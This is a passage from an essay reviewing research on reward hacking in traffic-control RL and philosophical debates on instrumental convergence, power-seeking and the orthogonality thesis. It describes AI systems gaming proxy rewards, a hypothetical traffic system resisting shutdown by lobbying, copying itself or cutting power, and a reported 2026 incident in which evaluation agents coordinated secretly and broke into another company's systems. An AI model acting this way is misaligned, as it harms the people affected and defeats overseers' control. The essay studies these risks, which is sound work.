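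By this definition, average speed is a reasonable proxy, because faster traffic means shorter journeys when people drive normally. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation because they measured it on the behaviour of their own networks. Faster traffic stopped meaning shorter journeys once a car parked on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

This suggests a remedy, which is to let the controller pursue the proxy but penalise it for getting into situations that human drivers rarely get into. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

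proxy reward − *λ* × √*χ*²

where *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To calculate it, take each combination of situation and action and divide its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy. Average this ratio over everything the new policy does, and subtract 1. Two identical policies score 0.

Suppose a ramp car is either moving or stationary, and human drivers are stationary 0.1% of the time. A policy that doubles this to 0.2% has a *χ*² of about 0.001, while one that is stationary 90% of the time has a *χ*² of about 809. The penalty is therefore very small for slight departures from human driving but very large for parking on the ramp.

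The penalty strength *λ* should be *σ*√(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and *σ* is how much the proxy varies under the base policy. A less reliable proxy therefore needs a stronger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy gain exceeds the penalty at this strength, the true reward has also improved, even though nobody measured it. The proof requires that the new policy does only things the base policy sometimes does. They also prove that the penalty can be too strong, because in some environments a better policy exists but no policy has a proxy gain larger than its penalty.

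Nobody can list every traffic situation and count how often it occurs, so the researchers estimate the ratios with a second neural network, a discriminator. It learns to tell the new policy's driving from the base policy's, and its output estimates the ratio for any situation and action. At each step, the training program subtracts an amount based on this estimate from the controller's reward. The discriminator and the controller take turns training.

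The table gives each traffic result as the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy (imitates human drivers) | −2.28 | 0.00 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | 3.53 |
| Proxy, *λ* = 0.00001 | −54.35 | 2.81 |
| Proxy, *λ* = 0.00002 | −1.35 | 30.28 |
| Proxy, *λ* = 0.00004 | −1.15 | 0.06 |
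| Proxy, *λ* = 0.0001 | −1.38 | 0.29 |
| Proxy, *λ* = 0.0002 | −1.85 | 0.29 |
| True reward itself | −0.93 | 0.11 |

Without the penalty, the controller did 25 times worse than the imitation of human driving. With the best penalty, it achieved about 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. A penalty that was too weak barely helped. With a penalty of 0.00002, the median looks fine, but the very large standard deviation means that at least one of the five runs still went badly wrong. An ordinary developer may see a smaller difference between training with and without the penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur without it.

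Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. The objection is fair, but in the traffic scenario a designer who followed the theory with only a rough idea of the correlation would probably have been all right. There *σ* was 0.0002, so for any correlation up to about 0.87 the formula gives a *λ* between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and both ends of that range beat the base policy.

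Liu and colleagues also found that the original method trained its discriminator too little, so some policies still strayed into situations the base policy never encountered. Their own method trains the controller to do as well as possible under the worst of all the rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. It improved the worst-case result in the traffic scenario and several others, but the designer still has to assume a correlation.

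Either method also needs an acceptable base policy. Traffic has one, because people already know how to merge.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Researchers choose a different kind of reward when training a car to drive well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. They developed eight "sanity checks" for the reward itself, so they could find faults without training a car.

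One check compares a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well for half the journey and then crashes. Almost anyone would rather the car stayed parked. Nine of the ten rewards gave enough information to compare the totals, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

Another check is to calculate how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, takes away 900 for a crash halfway, and gives nothing for staying parked. Nine successful trips then cancel out one crash. Those nine trips and the half-finished one cover 95 km, so any car that crashes less than once every 95 km scores better by driving than by staying parked.

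Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with estimates of how often human drivers crash. Even the strictest reward would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Real-world standards don't apply to one of the nine, which came from a racing video game, but they do apply to the other eight.

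These rewards err in the opposite direction from the city's objective, because the researchers rewarded progress so heavily, or penalised crashes so lightly, that a terrible driver could earn more reward than penalty. Leniency has a practical justification, since a beginner penalised too heavily for crashes may learn that staying still is safest and never get past that. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

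Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and suspect that trial and error had removed them. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had adjusted the reward until the car behaved satisfactorily. Adjusting the reward this way catches failures that appear during development, but the reward may still be wrong in situations that nobody tried.

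### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Some recent reward functions would give a controller much less reward for blocking the ramp. *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller for the lights that release cars onto a motorway. Its reward adds points for speed on three stretches of the motorway and subtracts points for crowding and for the length of the ramp queue. The speed terms add 3 points when all the traffic flows freely, while a full ramp subtracts only 1, so holding cars back could still raise the score. The designers therefore added a steep extra penalty that begins when the queue reaches 90% of the ramp's capacity. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) scores average speed on the merging lane separately from average speed on the motorway, so the motorway cars no longer count for more just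 because there are more of them. It also penalises waiting.

*Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a penalty for uneven queues at traffic lights, which would discourage a controller from sacrificing one street to help the others. It also uses the number of vehicles on a stretch of road as a proxy for congestion, but acknowledges that this doesn't directly measure delay.

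Training a controller directly on the right measure doesn't always work either. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on waiting time ended up with 320 seconds of waiting, while one trained on a "differential waiting" reward ended up with 4.4 seconds. Nothing suggests that the first controller was gaming its reward, and two conventional control methods did about as badly. The first controller may have failed to learn, which would be a good reason for designers to use proxies even when they can measure what they want.

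*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports the clearest new case of reward hacking, though the team wasn't looking for it. They want to put a self-driving car on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, and trained it in a simulator on a map of the city, where the same network drove many cars at once. The reward penalised any car that crossed a stop line while the light was red. But the stop lines covered only the lanes entering the junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty.

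Sisask and colleagues looked at 110 red-light violations on a standard driving benchmark and attributed about 16% of them to this trick. Most of the rest occurred because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training simulator. They propose adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red. This case partly answers the objection that researchers had rigged the earlier proxies to fail, because this flaw was an oversight by people who intended to use the result.

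The pattern in the merging experiment, where larger networks hacked their rewards more, is not a general law. Gigaflow, an earlier system with about ten times as many parameters, rarely ran red lights on the same benchmark, although Sisask and colleagues believe its reward was very similar. The systems also differed in other ways, including the maps they trained on, so this doesn't show that size was the reason.

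Sisask and colleagues gave their simulated drivers different penalties for crashing, to produce a mix of careful and reckless driving. Pairs in which both drivers had a very low penalty made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Raising the penalty for leaving the road made a difference only up to a quarter of its maximum. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the simulator also stops any car that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light.

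Some newer rewards still give troubling results under Knox's arithmetic. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes a reward of 25 points for arriving, and penalties of 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those figures alone, a car that hit another vehicle on seven trips out of ten and arrived on the other three would score slightly better than a parked one. The system may have other safeguards, so this doesn't predict how it drives. By contrast, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists among the rewards in use a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car could collect indefinitely.

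Designers can also ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tried this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, using Google's Gemini 3 for motorway driving, pandemic restrictions and insulin doses. Even when they gave the model an extremely detailed description of the reward they wanted, the reward it wrote was often no closer to that than the one it wrote with no description.

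Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had more success with comparisons. In their method, two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, together draw up a short list of things to measure. The program then invents pairs of outcomes, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown and more cases under a looser one, and asks a person or a language model which is better. It uses the answers to calculate how much weight to give each measurement. Across the three tasks, the resulting rewards ranked outcomes more accurately than those the language model wrote directly. The researchers did not have to run any simulated trips to obtain these rewards, so developers can learn what driving people dislike without letting a car drive that way.

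## What a system would need in order to carry out a drastic plan

The simulated cars could block a ramp or dodge a stop line just by steering, accelerating and braking. To empty a real city's roads permanently, a system would have to search widely enough to find the plan, understand people and institutions well enough to make it work, have ways to act other than controlling traffic lights, and finish before anyone stopped it.

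*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a similar list of conditions for catastrophes that an AI system causes on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Even all six together would not guarantee a catastrophe, and each step from the first failure to human extinction needs its own argument. Excellent performance on an intellectual task is evidence for at most one of those steps.

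### Search, knowledge, means and time

A signal controller that runs 500 junctions with four settings each can choose among 4⁵⁰⁰ combinations, but all of them are signal settings, so it could not, for example, confiscate car keys.

Suppose the city has a planning agent, built on a language model, with access to the city's computers. It can choose any plan it can write down, so it could write "ban all vehicles" on its first attempt. Turning that sentence into steps that work is much harder, because errors compound. If a plan has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better than these figures, so long plans become feasible quite quickly as reliability improves.

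The plan would also have to keep working once residents reacted to it. If every light stays red, drivers will wait a few minutes and then go through, and police officers will come out to direct traffic. The controller would register only a shrinking queue, with nothing in its data to explain it. A language model has learned from text about police officers, councils and emergency powers, so it could predict the reaction in general terms, but it would have less information about local details such as who has the key to the city's control room.

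Even without a connection to the city's cars, the planning agent might get people to stop them. For example, it could email the council and try to persuade it to ban cars.

Less dramatic plans could run for longer before anyone stopped them. Engineers would soon notice a city full of red lights and override the system, whereas a falsified accident record could go unnoticed for months. On the most drastic plan, killing everyone, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, and that some might adapt even to severe disruption. Evidence that an AI could paralyse a city's traffic therefore doesn't show that it could cause extinction. An argument for extinction must also explain why intervention and adaptation would both fail.

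Philosophers defined the far more capable planner so that it meets all four conditions. It is an open question whether a real system that starts with a network connection and a few accounts could come to meet them. It would have to acquire means that nobody had given it, and keep running while it did so. According to a well-known argument, doing both would help a system minimise accidents.

### Why fewer accidents could mean staying switched on

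The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) began *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot, and argued that even this robot would be dangerous without very careful design. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, explains why. The robot scores each possible future by the chess it will play. It will play none if someone unplugs it, so that future scores very low, and a robot that maximises its expected score will try to prevent it. If the robot predicts that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, killing the roboticist raises its expected score, because the scoring includes no penalty for murder.

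Omohundro called such tendencies *drives*, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. They also include gathering and protecting resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while some people at lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

The same logic applies to traffic. Suppose a system has immobilised every vehicle in the city, and the council is about to vote on switching it off. A shutdown would bring back the old traffic, so making a shutdown even slightly less likely lowers the expected number of accidents. The system could lobby councillors, copy itself to another computer or cut the power to the council chamber, and under its objective these actions would be judged only by their effect on accidents. A larger budget or control of more streets would help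 in the same way.

But this depends on how the system is scored. Suppose its designers subtract one point for every accident while it is running and stop counting when they switch it off. Running longer can then only lower its score, so if accidents still happen every day, it would score best if they switched it off at once. The same instruction, "minimise accidents", could therefore produce a system that resists shutdown or one that seeks it. The argument also weakens if the job has an end. A system that has to retime the lights on one street by Friday gains little from still running on Saturday.

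Bostrom generalised Omohundro's argument into a thesis called *instrumental convergence*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means help with so many different goals. These means are survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Later writers grouped much of this under the term "power".

### Having power and pursuing it

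In his thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent will do from what would be useful to it, and critics attack that inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe must show something stronger, that many agents would pursue power *so far* that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments do not show this.

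One of those arguments is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a small example, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent state, or keep running and settle in any of three others. If nobody knows what the agent values, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, so it keeps running in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version by shuffling the values among the states and counting how many shuffles favour the choice that leaves more options.

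Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, it contains the agent's favourite in nine cases out of twelve, and by the same count most agents would go in and stay. If this result is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. One could reply that a clever agent would treat all nine states as much the same, but that reply gives up counting states, which the original argument depended on.

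Thorstad also doubts that shuffled values tell us much about trained agents. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but that does not show that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favour crime, but it does not make the person more likely to commit a crime.

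In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow accepts more of Bostrom's argument. Gallow assumes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and that it chooses whatever satisfies them best on average. Gallow finds that such an agent would favour plans that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires (in many simple decisions, at least) and that lead to more choices later, but finds no such general bias towards survival or resources.

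An agent that prefers to have more choices may still risk its own destruction, as an example from Gallow shows. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same two options again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of being destroyed. In Gallow's model, an agent is more likely to choose plans for gaining power because they open up more choices, but less likely to choose them because their results are less predictable. Gallow wrote in an online discussion of a draft that it was difficult to know which effect would be stronger.

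### What survives the criticism

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney also assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and has unknown goals, but defines power as the range of outcomes, and of odds over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. Suppose one position offers every option that another does, and more. For some goals, the agent's best option is available only in the first position. For the rest, it is available in both, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

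Survival then counts as power, provided that a running system can, by doing nothing, get the same results as if it had been shut down. Tarsney admits that this assumption is slightly idealised. Tarsney and Gallow disagree here because Gallow allows an agent to care whether it is shut down or running but idle, and an agent that preferred being shut down would lose something by surviving.

The thought experiment specifies the traffic system's objective, so the argument does not need to assume random goals. If the objective counts every accident in the city, whether or not the system is running, then being shut down and staying idle give the same score, as Tarsney assumes. A system that only minimises accidents also has none of the scruples that compete with the desire for money in Thorstad's bank robber. The criticisms are therefore weakest against this literal optimiser and much stronger against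 the claim that systems people actually train will resemble it, a claim Tarsney does not defend. This does not settle whether a capable system would know that nobody wanted the plan and act on that knowledge.

Even an optimiser that takes its goal literally has to weigh the risk of attempting a drastic plan. Gallow says that being a billionaire would be useful, but that trying to become one takes time and may fail. If the traffic system's attempt to copy itself would alert the city's engineers and lead them to shut it down sooner, it would do better not to try.

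Tarsney accepts a similar limit. Many options have no ranking by power that holds for every agent, because an agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that finds most outcomes terrible wants a better chance at the few good ones. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would be worth seeking for almost any goal unless the agent's prospects were already good or it had to give up a great deal to try. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can get near such power, the thesis may predict very little. So the argument applies best to the hypothetical planner and only loosely to an agent in a city's planning office.

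Other philosophers have questioned different parts of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. If the paper is right, a traffic system could let the city rewrite its objective without being irrational. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts, including the obvious one, making success more probable, do not support his conclusion about the danger.

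Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on AI risk, concede that it is unsettled exactly how strong these arguments are. They suggest strengthening them by assuming more about an AI's surroundings. If people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals, an AI's desire to survive is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne need the argument only to lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points, not to show that catastrophe is the default.

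Some evidence now comes from real agents. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation by the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it was a generic capability that might help the group. These agents had a task rather than random desires, and they gathered means well beyond what the task required. Their behaviour is a better guide to the city's planning agent than any of the theorems. It also shows that the accounts an agent starts with do not set a firm limit on what it can reach. But getting better internet access is much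 less than what Thorstad says an argument for catastrophe must show.

### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) look for the danger in how a system learns. In one of their examples, a company puts millions of self-driving cars on the road and lets them keep learning there. The reward penalises accidents, driving below the legal speed and jerky movement. One day all the cars stop. When the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off along the highway at exactly the legal speed. With no passengers to interfere, they drive smoothly and have no accidents.

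In this plan the roads stay full of cars, but the cars carry no people, which is almost the reverse of the immobilised city. The designers included a term for usefulness, but they measured it by speed and forgot to require that anyone be in the car. The system would need very little to carry out the plan, because the cars already control their own doors and wheels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not call the result a catastrophe, though it would badly damage trust in the service.

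Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call misalignment *strategic* when the learning process changes the world in order to raise its reward. They call it *agnostic* when learning leaves the world as it is but harm follows later as a side effect. For example, self-driving cars could work exactly as intended and still lead to unrest because professional drivers lose their jobs. The researchers want to set such cases aside because any technology can have unforeseen effects, and every technology would count as unsafe under a definition that covered them all.

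The distinction sorts learning methods into three groups:

- **Learning from data** is not strategic. A program that learns to label photographs cannot affect which photograph comes next, so no choice of labels can push the world anywhere. The proof consists largely of this observation.
- **Reinforcement learning in a simulator** can be safe if a person who watches a simulated run can tell whether it is acceptable. If about 300 randomly chosen runs all pass, the developers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs are bad.
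- **Reinforcement learning in the real world** is unsafe, because even the test runs could do harm.

The condition on simulators can fail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that learns to make people happy by gradually making them less intelligent. If the simulator doesn't explicitly measure intelligence, a person watching the runs would see only happy users.

The scheme works fairly well for a signal controller. Its developers can train it in a simulator, watch for blocked ramps and stop its learning before they install it. The scheme fits language-model agents less well. They first learn from data, by predicting text, but developers then train them by reinforcement and give them tools. The proof about data assumes that a system's outputs do not change the situations it meets, but an agent that sends emails and runs code changes those situations all the time.

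More seriously, the definition concerns learning, but an agent can still plan after it has stopped learning. Suppose the city's planning agent behaves well in every simulated run, then finds a way to mislead the council in the real city. Under the definition, this harm would count as a side effect or as misuse, in the same category as drivers losing their jobs. But the agent chose its actions for their effect on people, which is what "strategic" ordinarily means. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so a rule about where agents may learn might not have prevented it.

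### Bounded services instead of agents

Perhaps nobody needs to build a system that could meet all four conditions. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people wrongly picture advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. Today's developers build systems that perform particular tasks, and Drexler expects that this could continue until these services together can do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. Agents would be one product among many, with no special role in driving progress.

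A city that worked this way might use one service to predict where crashes will happen, another to design safer junctions and a third to estimate delays. The council would compare the options and decide. Each service could be far better than any human engineer and still have a small, finite job. The design service would finish when it delivered a design, so it would gain nothing from controlling the council or running for another year. Drexler accepts that survival and resources are useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that they need not be useful for bounded goals, and that a collection of services with bounded goals does not form a single agent with an unbounded goal.

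A system can have a narrow task and still know a lot about the world. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which improves with broad knowledge but still only translates. Similarly, a service can give advice without aiming to have it accepted. A planning service that scores itself on actual accidents has an incentive to manipulate the council, because a rejected plan prevents no accidents. If it only estimates what would happen if the council adopted each plan, persuasion does not improve its score.

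Drexler does not present services as a complete solution, because they could help someone build a dangerous agent and bad actors could use them directly. The usual objection to relying on services is that people will want agents anyway. Tarsney expects developers to choose increasingly agentic systems because a system that carries out complex plans by itself can replace human labour, which makes it enormously valuable. Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which Thorstad examines, also includes the premise that there are strong incentives to build such systems.

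The reply has held up as a prediction, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks alone. It is weaker as an objection to Drexler's advice. A city may well want an agent that retimes its lights overnight without asking anyone, but it can have one without also letting it decide whether the city should have cars. Drexler argues that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over such strategic decisions. The boundary is harder to maintain in routine work, because an official who has approved the agent's last 4,000 speed limits without a change has little reason to keep reading them.

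## Whether a capable system would grasp what was meant and act on it

A system that planned to empty a city's roads permanently would have to predict how people would respond, for example that drivers would try to restart their cars, the police would override the traffic lights and the council would vote to switch it off. But a system that could predict all this would already have worked out that nobody wants the plan. Critics therefore object that the traffic example assumes a machine that is highly capable in every other way but can't understand a simple request.

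The objection is right that a capable system would know what was meant, but this doesn't show that the system would hold back. A good chess player knows what the opponent wants and uses that knowledge to prevent it. A system *understands* the intended goal if it can predict that residents would reject an empty road. It is *motivated* by that goal if it counts their rejection against the plan when choosing what to do. It also has to *keep to the goal under pressure*, even when the task turns out to be impossible, when nobody seems to be checking, or when other systems are already cutting corners.

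### The Maverick Nanny

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) attacked thought experiments like the traffic example. The nanny is an AI told to maximise human pleasure, and it does so by putting everybody on an intravenous drip. The paper also attacked the example of an AI that fills space with tiny smiling faces, which Yudkowsky had used against a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard replied that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

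Loosemore tried to show that these stories are contradictory as well as silly. He argued that a superintelligent AI would know its reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities may be wrong and it has to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that a design error is making it act against their intentions, and that the drip is an example. The story can continue only if the nanny answers "I don't care." That answer relies on what Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, by which no evidence of faulty reasoning can make a system reconsider a conclusion. A system that knew it was fallible could not accept this doctrine, so it would redesign itself to take more context into account.

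On this view, the traffic system would treat "immobilise every vehicle" as a sign of a mistake, like an engineer who calculates that a bridge needs no supports and rechecks the arithmetic. But the engineer's result is false, whereas a city where no vehicle moves does have almost no traffic accidents. In the city with two dials, the system could doubt the figure of 0.002 and every traffic count it had received, and still have no reason to doubt that fewer accidents score better, because its designers set that rule and the system did not infer it from anything.

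*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, makes the same point about the programmers' protest. Unless someone built the AI to use its programmers as a conscience, their dissatisfaction doesn't affect what it does. If someone did but left a loophole, the arrangement constrains the AI only weakly.

Yudkowsky thought it an extremely good idea for an AI to check its goals against what its programmers say they intended, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would operate on them first. Each is right about a different design. If approval adds points to the AI's score, it can earn them by altering the people who approve. If the AI may not act without approval, it needs approval for the brain surgery too.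 Developers could easily build the first design by accident. For example, a city that rewarded its planning agent for every plan the council accepted would give the agent a reason to manipulate the councillors.

Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a grimmer version. A user wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building with the Outcome Pump, a device that makes specified outcomes likely. The device assigns a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses its Regret Button. When something goes wrong, the user reaches for the button, but a flaming beam falls from the sky and flattens them before they can press it, so the device avoids the penalty.

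Loosemore was closer to right about how people would build capable AI. The paper contrasts logic-based systems, which calculate the expected score of explicit statements about the world, with "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints reasonably well. Loosemore noted that nobody had built a logic-based system with human-level general abilities, whereas about seven billion people were systems of the second kind. Language models are neural networks and look more like the second kind. Their goal isn't contained in a single line of code that could ruin everything if it were wrong. But such a system can understand an objection and still not act on it, as some people have shown by doing terrible things to victims they knew objected.

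### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is associated with the standard reply, that the genie knows but doesn't care. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, stresses that this does not describe a disobedient AI. The genie cares about the objective it received and pursues it exactly, but not about what its makers meant by it.

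Bensinger argues that programmers write the objective at the start, when they do not fully understand what they value. The system may later understand their values much better than they do, but it will still act on what they wrote. Telling it to adopt the right goal once it is clever enough to find one would not solve this, because the programmers would have to write that instruction, including the test for which goal is right, with the same imperfect understanding.

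The institute's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares this to evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but this has not led them to find contraceptives abhorrent.

This argument refutes the claim that understanding is enough by itself. It applies less to systems that developers can still change after the systems understand what was meant, because it assumes that people finalise the objective before the system gains that understanding.

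### Reasoning about means and about goals

Philosophers have a version of the objection that doesn't depend on anyone protesting. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity as resting on two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake.

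They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A system that escapes human control needs *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A foot soldier with instrumental intelligence finds ways to carry out an order, but a general has to keep reassessing what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

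Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. People who warn about AI expect it to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. It is unclear why a program that can look far enough beyond the game to notice banks and power switches would not also notice that its goal was a poor one. The same question applies to a traffic system that moves from retiming lights to manipulating the council. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument for existential risk is unsound as it stands, though they accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

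Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal but doubts that it would change that goal. To decide whether another goal is better, the system needs a criterion, and its only criterion is its current goal. A system that minimises accidents might well consider aiming for safe and convenient travel instead, but it would judge both aims by which would lead to fewer accidents, and so keep the one it had.

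The Go program may also be able to consider the thoughts missing from its list. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a proposition from being able to conclude that it is true. A very intelligent system is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is false, and a clever program will reject it. If someone rewrites the statement to be about suffering or the Ten Commandments, the program can accept it as true and carry on, because it was never trying to reduce suffering or keep the commandments.

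In one exception, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal would leave more paperclips in existence.

A more hopeful exception requires three disputed philosophical theses to be true together: objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them would move it to act on them. Häggström calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it. But he admits that the reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals such as maximising paperclips are possible.

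The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its obsession. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. This answer settles what a pure maximiser would do, so the traffic example holds as a thought experiment. But a city could not use it to work out whether the system it has just bought is a pure maximiser. People mostly are not, and Häggström attributes their flexibility to confusion about what their final goals are, if they have any. A trained network could be confused in the same way, which might make it easier for people to live with.

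### Goals that nobody can write down

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the literal optimiser and tries to argue that it would end up behaving well. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether anything counts as a paperclip once there is no paper left to clip. "Accident" has the same problem. The city would have to decide whether to count a scraped bumper in a car park, or two empty driverless cars that touch at walking pace. Nobody can list all the answers in advance, so the system will have to learn what its goal is.

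A system may not be able to learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some standard, that standard looks like the real goal, and if it has no standard, it is only changing its mind at random. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma and answers that the system can seek coherence, adjusting its goals and beliefs together until they fit as well as possible and treating all of them as open to revision. People work out what they really want in the same way, over some years.

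Coherence alone does not make anyone good, as Petersen acknowledges by imagining a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. The argument therefore adds another step. Software can copy, split and replace itself, so a system that makes long-term plans has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, and has to regard its successors as carrying on the same project. It should likewise see its designers as earlier participants in that project. Their reasons for wanting paperclips then help to settle what counts as a paperclip, and something nobody can use would not qualify. The designers' goals are tied to other people's in the same way, so the system would fit its goal to everyone's, which is at least close to ethical reasoning.

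Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be "superethical", but excludes goals simple enough to need no interpretation. If someone could specify a prototype paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, then "we would still be in serious trouble". A city that asks for fewer accidents leaves room for interpretation, and a system interpreting that request might ask why anyone dislikes accidents. But developers have strong practical reasons to ask instead for a lower number in the police database, since they can compute it. That goal needs no interpretation, so Petersen's argument that interpretation could lead to ethics would not apply.

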